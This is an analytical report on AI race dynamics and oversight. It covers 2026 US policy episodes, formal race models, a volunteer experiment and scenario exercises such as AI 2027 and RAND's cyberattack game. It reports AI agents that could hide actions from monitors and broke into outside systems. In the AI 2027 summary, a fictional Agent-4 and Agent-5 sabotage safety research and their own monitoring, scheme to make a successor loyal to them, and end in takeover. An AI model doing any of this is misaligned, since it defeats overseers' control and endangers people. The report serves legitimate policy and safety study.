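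METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that their external pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. Outsiders therefore had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that it was safe to resume.

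### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to four layers of checks: internal controls, a team to verify that they work, an independent external auditor, and a board committee to oversee the rest. Trump called the one-page document morally binding and praised self-regulation, but he does not share the fear that AI could escape human control and says its development cannot be slowed, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026).

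Under the June order the government examined models, while under the accord the companies police themselves. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) concludes that the White House "apparently went in the other direction". That fairly describes who does the checking, but the accord did not replace the June process, and it covers dangers that the hacking benchmark does not. The companies promised to monitor models during both training and deployment and to prevent them from gaining unintended access to other systems, areas where failures had just occurred.

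Five days later Trump created a Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal policy. Its stated purpose is to keep America in the lead. It will consult AI companies, infrastructure operators, consumers and religious groups, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI.

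The accord became more specific on 3 December, when officials and the companies agreed on dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists them:

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce how they will monitor models' alignment and stop them from entering other systems unexpectedly |
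| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

These deadlines are useful because outsiders can see whether a company has hired an auditor, though they will find it harder to see whether the auditor has enough access or time. METR and Redwood needed six days to investigate one incident, and an auditor covering a whole company will need far longer.

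Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force. The accord was still voluntary in December, so a company that missed a deadline would risk embarrassment and perhaps damage to its relations with the administration.

### The encryption warnings of December 2026

At about the same time, AI caused another cyber scare. Anthropic announced that unreleased Claude models had found a new theoretical way to attack mathematical problems that encryption depends on. The company said nobody could yet use it for a practical attack.

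On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director confirmed that several AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". But *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled markets before the administration and the AI companies coordinated their statements.

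OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and five other technology companies backed the government's call for stronger encryption, according to Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*. The response was therefore to strengthen the systems at risk, with no new limits on the models that had found the weakness. This makes sense because limiting the models would not remove the mathematical weakness, and somebody else might find it too.

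The warnings also showed a limit of the June process, which gives officials access to a model before its developer shares it with trusted partners. The Claude models had made their discovery before release, and officials learned about it because the companies told them.

### Does the source of the danger matter?

One explanation for these differences is that oversight tightens when leaders see AI as the danger and loosens when they see a rival as the danger. The episodes of 2025 and 2026 support this only in part:

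| Episode | Apparent source of danger | What happened to oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Salt Typhoon, January 2025 | A rival state | The inquiry ended, probably for unrelated reasons |
| Mythos, spring 2026 | A model that attackers could use | Voluntary government testing expanded |
| Open-weight exemption, August 2026 | Attackers with open models, and competition with China | The government left these models out of its tests |
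| Agent incidents, July to September 2026 | AI agents | Developers paused training and some tests, and Trump chose a voluntary accord |
| Encryption discoveries, December 2026 | Methods that AI had found | Officials urged stronger encryption |

The explanation fits the developers well. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped profitable work after their own agents had caused trouble, while the competitor clauses in developers' safety policies loosen safeguards in response to a rival's actions. Salt Typhoon is very weak evidence for the explanation, however, because the administration would probably have dismissed the board's members anyway.

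The White House's response is harder to explain. The government expanded its testing before Mythos had attacked anyone. By September the agents had broken into real organisations, so if the explanation were right, the response to them should have been stronger. Instead, Trump ruled out slowing development and accepted the companies' promises to check themselves.

Perhaps Trump did not see AI as the main danger. That would be consistent with the explanation but make it difficult to test, since what leaders do is often the best evidence of what they fear. Leaders may also not know the source of an attack at first, a problem RAND has explored in exercises on AI-driven cyberattacks. Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in on the 16th, but OpenAI did not find until the 20th that its own agents were probably responsible. If a government had blamed a foreign state during those four days, it might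 have rushed more AI into use.

The White House's choices are better explained by how much each check would delay a release. Officials accepted measures that would hardly delay one, such as a voluntary test of up to 30 days and audits that companies can arrange alongside their other work. They cut the test period from 90 days, exempted open models and rejected a slowdown. They wanted more information about AI because they feared it, but competition made them limit the time spent getting it.

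Developers made larger sacrifices in August and September, probably because their own systems were failing and another break-in could have been very expensive. Apart from the shelved release, their pauses still lasted weeks at most. None of these episodes shows what the companies or the White House would do if making a model safe took a year and a rival was three months behind.

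## Models and experiments on safety in a race

Theorists have used simple models to work out how much safety a developer would give up to stay ahead of a rival. In a model from 2013, the developer gives up more when its lead is small and when each side fears the other's success. In an experiment published in 2026, players in a simulated technology race tended to copy a competitor's unsafe choices, and there was weaker evidence that they took more risks after falling behind. Some researchers deny that a country gains by racing, but a country might still race if it expected its rival to race anyway.

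### Why the leader cuts its own safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its speed is its capability minus its safety level. The fastest team wins, and its AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

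Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's enmity, or how much it minds a rival winning. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who succeeds, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the trailing team can win only by choosing a level just below *s* − *d*. It would then succeed with probability of about *s* − *d*, which is the value of overtaking. If it lets the leader win, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the trailing team. Overtaking is better when *s* − *d* > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *d*/*e*.

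The leader therefore loses the race if its safety level is above *d*/*e*. A lower level adds risk for no benefit. Its best choice is *d*/*e*, or complete safety if its lead *d* is at least as large as the enmity *e*. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula, which also holds for more than two teams because only the team in second place threatens the leader.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. If enmity rises to 1, safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. Halving the lead to 0.1 while enmity stays at 0.5 has the same effect.

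In this model, the more capable team always wins, but the threat of being overtaken is enough to make it lower its safety level. Even at an enmity of 1, the leader can keep a safety level equal to its lead in capability, because a rival that has dropped every precaution can't gain any more ground by cutting safety.

### What a crisis could change

A geopolitical crisis could raise enmity by making a rival's success more frightening. In peacetime, a government might expect to lose some trade and influence if a rival builds powerful AI. If the two countries are close to war, the government might expect the rival to use that AI to defeat it.

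A crisis could also shrink the lead that a government thinks it has. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two countries can easily disagree about who is ahead. Officials in a crisis would have less time to check an alarming intelligence report. If the report wrongly convinced both sides that a lead of 0.2 was only 0.1, the leader would needlessly give up half its safety. In the race branch of *AI 2027*, fictional decision-makers prioritize staying ahead of a rival over resolving a safety warning.

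An emergency could have the opposite effect if it made people more afraid of AI itself. Enmity in this model measures how bad a team considers a rival's success compared with a disaster. Suppose a team values its own success at 100, a rival's success at 50 and a disaster at 0, which gives an enmity of 0.5. If an accident convinces both teams that a disaster would be worth −100, the rival's success is a quarter of the way down from the best outcome to the worst, so enmity falls to 0.25. A team with a lead of 0.2 then raises its safety level from 0.4 to 0.8. This fits the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic after the break-ins of summer 2026, though fear of AI may not have been the only reason for them.

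All of this assumes that precautions slow development and that teams can cut them freely. Abiri disputes the first assumption, arguing that well-designed rules often help innovation by reducing uncertainty, as environmental standards did for electric cars. That may be true of clear rules on liability or record-keeping, but it is less convincing for a test that keeps a finished model off the market for two months. The second assumption fails if a law requires the test, since the developer can then skip it only by breaking the law or persuading the government to change it.

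### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average chance of disaster when teams don't know everything about each other. The table applies their formulas to teams whose capabilities vary at random between 0 and 2, so skill can matter up to twice as much as dropping every precaution.

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
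|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams generally make the race more dangerous because the leader is more likely to have somebody close behind. An exception occurs when skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. If capabilities range from 0 to 5 and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to about 1%. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

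Surprisingly, more information can make teams less safe. A team that doesn't know where it stands gains little from a small cut in safety, because the cut will rarely decide the race but will make any victory more dangerous. A team that knows a rival is just behind has a much stronger reason to cut safety. But when enmity and the importance of skill are both low, teams can be safer if they know everyone's capabilities than if they know only their own.

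The model covers only information about who is ahead. It contains no regulator, customer or employee who could respond to evidence that a system is dangerous, so it can't show whether publishing that evidence would help. It therefore doesn't support the White House's decision to stop CAISI, the government's testing centre, from publishing its assessments. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can damage the trust rivals need to reach an agreement.

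### An experiment with online volunteers

Researchers can't randomly assign governments to an AI race, so the experimental evidence comes from volunteers. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*; 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 338.

Each participant played a company competing with one anonymous rival. In every round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. From the fifth round onwards, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, which gives an average of nine rounds. Players also earned points in each round:

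| Player's choice | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The player who had gone furthest won another 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Only a winner could suffer a setback, which meant losing everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

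Players in both groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time, although the researchers had predicted more caution in the group with a maximum risk of 90% than in the group with a maximum of 60%. Players' willingness to gamble, measured in a separate task, didn't predict their choices.

In the 10% group, which the researchers added later, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time. The difference was small to moderate and barely statistically significant, and it was no longer clear after the analysis adjusted for players' characteristics. The groups also differed in other ways. For example, South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group but only 23% of the 60% group.

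The payoffs may explain why the size of the risk mattered so little, since even a tiny lead was worth enough to give a cautious player a good reason to take one risk. In a nine-round race against a rival who always chooses Safe, a player who does the same ties and earns 59 points. A player who chooses Unsafe once wins the whole prize, with a setback risk of only 10% even in the most dangerous group, and can expect about 99 points.

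### Copying a rival and falling behind

After their predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players copied their rivals. If a player had just chosen Safe and the race was level, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high when the rival had just chosen Unsafe. A 50% chance of choosing Unsafe, for example, would rise to about 65%.

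This result is only suggestive. Both players in a pair may take risks for some other reason, such as an early choice by one of them that affected the whole race. In an analysis that allowed for differences between pairs, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. The researchers also caution that one round's choice did not necessarily cause the next, because both depend on everything that happened earlier.

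The finding in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 34%, which would raise a 50% chance to 57%. The effect was barely significant (*p* = 0.048) when the analysis included players' first choices, and not significant (*p* = 0.113) when it excluded them.

When a player had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated pattern reversed, and players who were ahead were more likely to choose it again. A simpler analysis that ignored these differences found no overall tendency for players who were behind to take more risks. The experiment therefore gives some support to the idea that falling behind makes people act less safely, but much less than the paper's title suggests.

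Fernández Domingos and Han also modelled what would happen if players gradually adopted the strategies that earned most. With a maximum risk of 10%, always choosing Unsafe did best. At 60%, the best strategy was to start Unsafe and then copy the rival, and at 90% it was to start Safe and then copy. The real players showed no such change between 60% and 90%. The model fitted their behaviour best when the simulated players often changed strategy at random and responded only weakly to earnings.

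A larger experiment could settle whether people copy a rival's risks, but it wouldn't show what governments do. A president has to consider advisers, allies, laws and voters, and may know less about a rival's progress than a player who can see the score. Governments also argue about whether a system is unsafe, whereas the game gave players a button labelled "Unsafe". Above all, a setback in the game hurt only the winner, so a player who fell behind could take risks without endangering anyone else. A country that might lose control of a powerful AI would be putting others in danger too.

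The experiment didn't test an emergency either, because every player had a rival throughout. Researchers could come closer to testing one by telling some pairs, at a random moment, that one player had jumped ahead, and by making both players lose their earnings after a setback. They could then compare choices before and after the news.

### Does a country gain by racing?

The usual case for racing treats it as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that this misjudges the payoffs. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI at least as good as the best humans at all cognitive work. They begin with the payoffs that supporters of racing seem to assume and then revise them:

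| What happens | Value to a country on the usual view | Revised value |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side races | 3 | 3 |
| Only this country races | 4 | 3 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |

They assign a lower value to a race between both sides because it makes several disasters more likely, including losing control of AI, war to stop a rival from getting it first, and malicious use of a system that works as intended. A race also makes safety research less useful. Officials can learn from an evaluation that a model is dangerous, but this helps little if they feel unable to stop. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it.

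Racing alone is less valuable because the winner might not be able to dominate everyone else. Spies could steal the leading model, and a desperate rival could sabotage or bomb the data centres that run it. A country may also need a very large lead to turn better AI into military control, though the usual view often assumes that arriving first is enough.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. Their revised numbers support this only in the strict sense, because racing is still as good as holding back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races. They intend the numbers only as a ranking, though, and if racing alone were valued slightly lower, holding back would be better against a rival that also held back.

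The decision would then depend on trust. If racing alone were worth 2.5, a country should hold back only if it thought there was more than a two-thirds chance that its rival would do the same. In a crisis, that estimate could easily fall below two-thirds even if neither country's plans had changed. If a race were so likely to end in human extinction that a race between both sides was worth less than 0, a country would do better to hold back even if its rival raced.

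Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. They think such certainty is unrealistic, partly because one country's decision to race makes the other's more likely. Rendall and colleagues similarly argue that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, so an American sprint could provoke it to do so. The risk of provoking a rival is the best argument for restraint, but it is much easier to act on before a crisis than during one, when each side may interpret a pause as a trick.

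Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum prefer agreements that each side can verify and enforce. They also consider deterrence, in which countries threaten to sabotage any rival project that comes too close to superintelligence. Deterrence might buy time for safety work, but if cyberattacks stopped working, a country might have to threaten missile strikes. It could then attack a data centre because it wrongly believed a dangerous system was inside.

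### When a shared disaster fails to deter

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that countries won't slow down as the possible disaster gets worse if the disaster would hurt both sides equally and the rival is about to deploy its own system. In that case, a country that waits gives up the prize without becoming any safer.

Suppose a powerful AI has an 80% chance of being safe. If it is safe, it is worth 100 to the country that deploys it first and nothing to the other. If it isn't, each country loses 500. Deployment costs 10 either way. On average, deploying first is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 500 − 10, or −30. Letting the rival deploy an equally risky system is worth −0.2 × 500, or −100.

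| Loss to each country in a disaster | It deploys first | Its rival deploys first | Nobody deploys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | −30 | −100 | 0 |
| 1,000 | −130 | −200 | 0 |

In both rows, a country's expected payoff is 70 higher if it deploys first than if its rival does. The expected loss from a disaster is the same whoever deploys, so it does not affect this difference. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for cases in which a country deploys despite expecting a net loss. The region grows as the disaster gets worse, because deployment produces an expected net loss in more cases while the incentive to go first stays the same.

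The last column shows how much the result depends on the assumption that somebody will deploy. If waiting could lead to nobody deploying, the size of the disaster would matter a great deal. Tan acknowledges an earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which mutual restraint is stable if the harm from misalignment is greater than the advantage of going first. He says their model covers the decision to enter a race, while his covers a race already under way. The two models are therefore compatible. Leaders have to judge which situation they are in, and a crisis may make them assume too early that the race has already begun.

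Tan's result also differs from that of Armstrong and colleagues. In their model, the leader builds a safer system when the potential disaster is worse. Another team can overtake the leader only by building a more dangerous system, so overtaking raises the risk of disaster. In Tan's basic model, both countries' systems are equally dangerous.

If a country thinks its own system is safer, fear of a disaster can make it race harder. If it gives its own system an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's 70%, the advantage of going first rises from 70 to 120, and to 170 if the possible loss doubles to 1,000. Tan sees this reasoning in statements by the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. They may be right about their rivals, but at most one of the three companies can be the safest.

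Tan proposes two ways to change the incentives. Governments could make developers deposit money and forfeit it if they deploy a system without an independent safety certificate. In his model, the deposit would have to be twice each side's loss from a disaster, which is impossible if the loss is the end of civilisation. But deposits could work for smaller disasters, and even a partial deposit would discourage some unsafe deployments. The countries could instead agree to share the winner's gains. In the first example, the loser would need about 48% of them, and it is hard to imagine two hostile governments agreeing to that during a crisis.

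Tan also predicts that a limited AI disaster would not slow the race, because the winner would still take everything. The pauses of summer 2026 are some evidence against this, since OpenAI and Anthropic stopped part of their work after much smaller incidents. But those companies could have lost customers or faced legal trouble after another break-in, and private penalties of this kind do deter developers in Tan's model.

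## Scenario exercises on AI races and crises

Researchers also study AI races and crises through written scenarios, which describe step by step what might happen, and tabletop exercises, in which people play officials, companies or states. In the scenario *AI 2027*, a committee keeps using a suspect AI system because a Chinese rival is two months behind. Across 43 sessions of the game Intelligence Rising, no team delayed deploying its most powerful AI because of safety fears. But officials and analysts who responded to a simulated AI cyberattack in a RAND exercise wanted better ways to examine AI systems.

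### The warning about Agent-4

Kokotajlo and colleagues published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that leads the AI race, and DeepCent, its Chinese rival. They wrote it one period at a time, asking what would happen next, and started over many times until they found the story plausible.

By September 2027 OpenBrain has built Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. With 300,000 copies at work, the company makes a year's progress in AI methods every week. Training rewarded Agent-4 mainly for succeeding at difficult tasks, and for honesty only where somebody could check it. As a result, it pursues success and treats the company's written rules as an obstacle. It is helping to design its successor, Agent-5, and plans to make Agent-5 serve Agent-4 instead of following those rules.

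OpenBrain has three reasons to suspect that Agent-4 is misaligned. First, copies of Agent-4 get better at some safety research when random noise disturbs them. Noise normally makes a system worse, so the improvement suggests that the noise disrupted deliberate sabotage. Second, probes of the network's internal activity suggest that Agent-4 thinks about deception and AI takeover when its work gives it no reason to. But the probes sometimes give false alarms, and every alarm so far could have been false. Third, the safety team has deliberately built misaligned models and found that its methods would not reliably detect or remove the problem. This shows that OpenBrain could miss misalignment in Agent-4, but not that Agent-4 is misaligned.

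OpenBrain's safety team wants to stop using Agent-4 until it can run more tests, and to have an older model, Agent-3, design a more transparent system. The company's leaders take the proposal seriously, but the evidence against Agent-4 is circumstantial, and DeepCent is only two months behind, so a pause could give China the lead.

A whistleblower then leaks the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, and foreign governments call for a pause. The White House expands an existing contract with OpenBrain to set up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government representatives. The worried researchers ask the committee to end all internal use of Agent-4. Their opponents answer that a slowdown would give up the American lead unless the government could sabotage the Chinese project or negotiate a last-minute treaty. OpenBrain's chief executive proposes more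 safety training and better monitoring as a compromise that would let the company continue at almost full speed.

### Two outcomes of the same meeting

In the race branch, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain edits its written rules and does a little retraining, which removes the warning signs but not the misalignment.

OpenBrain's monitoring fails because the monitors fall behind the systems they watch. Agent-5 is cheaper to run than Agents 3 and 4, and OpenBrain sees little point in paying more for a less capable model, so the even older Agent-2 does most of the monitoring. Agent-5 has also designed much of the monitoring system and is trying to sabotage it. An auditor who checked only whether OpenBrain had kept its safety checks would miss these problems, because nobody has waived a rule or dismissed the monitoring staff, and on paper OpenBrain has added safeguards.

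The committee sees no bad news and gives Agent-5 more autonomy. China, now three months behind, offers major concessions in exchange for a treaty to pause, but OpenBrain's leaders persuade the President that there is no reason to stop while America is winning. In 2030 AI systems kill almost everyone with biological weapons.

In the slowdown branch, the committee has the same evidence but votes 6–4 the other way, because of public pressure and its own fears of misalignment. Two of the ten members change sides, and as a result humans stay in control.

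OpenBrain keeps Agent-4 running at first but locks the memory that its copies share, so they have to communicate in English, which people and older models can read. It also brings in several dozen outside researchers, which gives it about five times as much expertise in preventing misalignment. The team then questions isolated copies of earlier versions about their research. The copies contradict one another because they can no longer coordinate their answers, and this finally convinces OpenBrain's leaders to switch Agent-4 off.

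All this takes about a month. If DeepCent needs two months to reach OpenBrain's level, a month's pause would use up about half the lead. A pause with a fixed end date would therefore have been reasonable, but nobody proposes one to the committee. The researchers want to stop for as long as it takes, and their opponents want to continue. Kokotajlo and colleagues also chose how quickly the investigation would succeed, and real researchers might have nothing conclusive after a month.

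The slowdown lets DeepCent catch up. OpenBrain's next model, Safer-1, reasons in plain English that people can check, but it speeds up AI research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. The President then uses the Defense Production Act to transfer most of the computing power of five trailing American companies to OpenBrain, which raises its share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. The companies' leaders accept this without going to court because they get a role in the combined project.

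The safer ending therefore depends on a reserve of computing power that the government can redirect. A country without one would find it much harder to pause. OpenBrain's caution also does not make DeepCent careful. China's leaders suspect that their own system has the same fault, but they fear falling further behind and settle for a quick fix.

### What the authors claim for the scenario

Kokotajlo and colleagues recommend neither branch. They reject many of the choices in both, though they think slowing down is better than racing. In the scenario's notes, Kokotajlo and Lifland add that they are not trying to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and hope the events they describe never happen.

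According to the notes, the authors' median date for artificial general intelligence was somewhat later than the date in the story, which is closer to the one they considered most likely. The median and the most likely date can differ because a forecaster who thinks 2027 is the most likely single year may still assign most of the probability to later years.

The race ending of AI 2027 was written first because it followed from what seemed most plausible. The slowdown ending was harder to write because it had to reach a good outcome from a difficult starting point. AI 2027 also calls it very plausible that nobody would catch a system like Agent-4 in the first place, in which case the committee would never vote on whether to slow down.

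A careful scenario can show that a series of events is possible, but extra detail makes the series less probable. Suppose the scenario's race branch needs five things to happen: the monitors find evidence, someone leaks it, the government sets up a committee, the committee votes to continue, and the quick fixes fail. If each has a 70% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole sequence has only about a 17% chance. The scenario's main warning is largely unaffected, because a company could ignore the same evidence without a leak or a committee.

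The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, also ran tabletop exercises during its research. Kokotajlo and colleagues say the exercises forced them to be much more concrete than people usually are when discussing AI, and that they explored many other branches. They do not report how often players paused or raced after a warning like the one about Agent-4. The exercises may have made the story more realistic, but they are not evidence that a real committee would probably vote to continue.

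### How Intelligence Rising works

The game Intelligence Rising provides more systematic evidence. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 sessions of the game, totaling almost 200 hours, that three facilitators ran between September 2020 and July 2024.

Players divide into four teams. Two represent the governments of the United States and China, and two represent technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. In each turn, which represents about two years, a team chooses two policy actions and decides where to direct its AI research effort. A policy action can be almost anything, from offering a treaty to blockading Taiwan. Teams commit to their choices without knowing the others' choices, and can keep some of their own secret. The facilitator then decides what happens, often by rolling dice and taking account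 of each team's diplomatic, military and cyber strength.

Teams do research to gain access to more advanced technology, up to "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Each team that deploys such a system rolls dice to determine whether it is safe, and a single failure is enough to make the game end badly. For example, if two teams each have an 80% chance of deploying a safe system, the chance that both systems are safe is 64%.

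Most sessions had 8 to 12 players. Players came from AI companies, think tanks, insurers, universities and training courses. About half of the sessions took place in Britain. Five were at conferences for effective altruism, a movement whose members often already worry about AI risk. At least 39 of the 43 sessions included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

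### What players did as the finish approached

When research was public, the technology companies almost always raced. They told governments that safety was important but spent most of their own research effort on making AI more capable. Near the end, they hurried to fill the gaps in their safety research or tried to persuade governments to pay for it.

In almost every session, the facilitator asked the team about to deploy whether it wanted to wait. No team delayed because of imminent safety concerns. If all 43 sessions had reached this point and were independent, this result would be unlikely if the true rate of such delays were above about 7%.

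Some players paused earlier, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that stopping before reaching the most advanced systems often prevented a catastrophe, although they consider such caution perhaps less realistic. That doubt fits the race models, in which a team loses more by waiting when a rival is close behind. The game suggests that a government that wants a pause should agree to one well before anyone is ready to deploy.

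Few sessions produced a deal to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly, and these deals were fragile. The facilitator could ask each team in secret whether it was complying, and usually at least one team with substantial research resources was cheating. Players rarely prioritized audits of AI companies, which might have exposed the cheating.

In quite a few sessions, the side losing the race attacked the leader to stop it from deploying. Running the game made Gruetzemacher and colleagues much more worried about war. They came to think that rivals need to guarantee each other's independence before the technology arrives, because a government that expects the winner to dominate it has little to lose by attacking.

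Oversight sometimes weakened without any emergency. Governments that acted firmly on AI safety in the early turns could lose interest and move on to other goals. In most sessions, governments responded to problems from the last generation of AI while companies were already building the next one. Government players might still be discussing misinformation when a company was close to automating much of the workforce.

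### How the rules encourage a race

Some of this behaviour follows from the design of the game:

| Rule | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Companies' research creates new problems unless governments regulate it early | Players start in a race and have to work to leave it |
| AI advances faster than the designers expected when they wrote the rules | Governments have few turns in which to respond |
| Each team has its own conditions for victory | A team may lose by waiting |
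| Safety usually depends on dice even after a successful treaty | More caution cannot guarantee a good ending |

The designers made these choices because they wanted players to experience rapid progress and because a faster pace kept the political situation familiar until the end. Real AI development then turned out to be closer to the game's pace than to the designers' own forecasts. But because the game starts with a race, its outcomes cannot be used to estimate how likely a race is.

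The finding that no team delayed deployment has a similar weakness. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI on the final turn, so they could not wait and deploy later, as a real company could. Players may also want to see how the story ends, and their mistakes do no real harm. Still, it is striking that no team waited, since many of the players already worried about AI and should have been more cautious than most people.

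The three facilitators designed the game, ran it, decided the results of players' actions and reported the lessons. They had written records of only 17 sessions, or 40% of the total. Each facilitator listed answers to the same questions, and they grouped the answers together. They acknowledge that their impressions are not independent, because they had exchanged lessons for years. They relied on memory rather than a count when they reported that something "often" happened.

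Gruetzemacher and colleagues' memory is probably more reliable for the absence of deployment delays than for most other findings, because they asked teams directly about delaying, and a team that refused to deploy after hours of racing would have been hard to forget. The finding that players representing the Chinese government took safety at least as seriously as those representing the American government is much weaker. Most players were European or American, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues admit that a confident performance may not be accurate.

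### RAND's Robot Insurgency

RAND's exercises put players in the middle of a crisis instead of at the start of a race. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour exercise, held over two months starting in spring 2025. Players took the parts of senior members of the US National Security Council, and the facilitator played the National Security Advisor. Current or former government officials filled 17 of the 50 places, and analysts filled the rest. All 11 players in the last run had government experience, compared with only one of the 12 in the run before it.

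In the first turn, a massive cyberattack hits self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, players learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. The agents, whose motives are unknown, have spread around the world and begun to take over factories.

In the first turn, players' recommendations depended on whom they suspected:

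| Suspected attacker | Preferred response | Attitude to China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and mobilise to prevent a Chinese move in places such as the Taiwan Strait | Opponent |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable partner |
| A rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly before the agents spread | Necessary partner |

Players saw these responses as incompatible because the United States could hardly send forces to confront China while asking it to help shut down networks. If officials had blamed China in the first turn and started to mobilise, they would have had to ask for its help a week later. Players in all four runs therefore wanted a back channel to Beijing in place before any crisis and a faster way to find out who was behind an AI attack.

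With good monitoring, a developer would have complete records of its agents' actions and could quickly tell officials whether the attacking agents were its own. After the real break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI took days to find that its agents were probably responsible. Players identified several measures that make sense whoever the attacker is, including strengthening defences for power and water systems and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

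Smith and colleagues report no proposal to relax AI oversight in any of the four runs. Players wanted the government to be able to capture and study AI models quickly, trace their owners, and determine whether an attack was deliberate or accidental. They were less sure how to organise this. Most AI experts work for private companies, so some players suggested a partnership with AI developers, while others preferred a team inside the government. Either arrangement would give officials more information about AI systems than they have now.

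In every run, some players argued that the country would need AI to defend itself against AI attacks, and asked for plans to develop and deploy it rapidly. This request could have led to weaker checks. Smith and colleagues do not record whether anyone discussed how to test these defensive systems before deploying them. A defensive AI needs access to the same networks as the attacker, so a fault in it could add to the damage.

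The lack of any proposal to relax oversight is also weaker evidence than it seems. The scenario included no mandatory test or waiting period for players to waive. RAND's notetakers looked for important questions, useful capabilities and plans worth preparing, categories that suit requests for new tools better than proposals to drop existing rules. By the second turn, players also knew that AI was the attacker, which made closer scrutiny the obvious response.

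### A race to AGI and a national champion

RAND has also published an exercise called Two Moonshots, whose scenario is closer to an arms race. As Girven outlines in the project's newsletter, China announces a $200 billion effort to build AGI within twelve months, while an American company claims to have it already. Players have to decide how seriously to take both claims.

Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, found that players' recommendations depended on how much time they thought they had, which in turn depended on what they meant by AGI. Players who believed that the first country to get AGI would gain an important advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to bypass its traditional processes.

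This is the clearest sign in RAND's exercises that a race could weaken oversight. The processes might include safety reviews, but they might also be budget procedures or consultations between departments, which could be harmless to skip. Players with the same information also disagreed about how urgent the situation was. In a real crisis, an adviser who defines AGI as a system that quickly becomes superhuman may want to drop a review that another adviser thinks there is plenty of time to finish.

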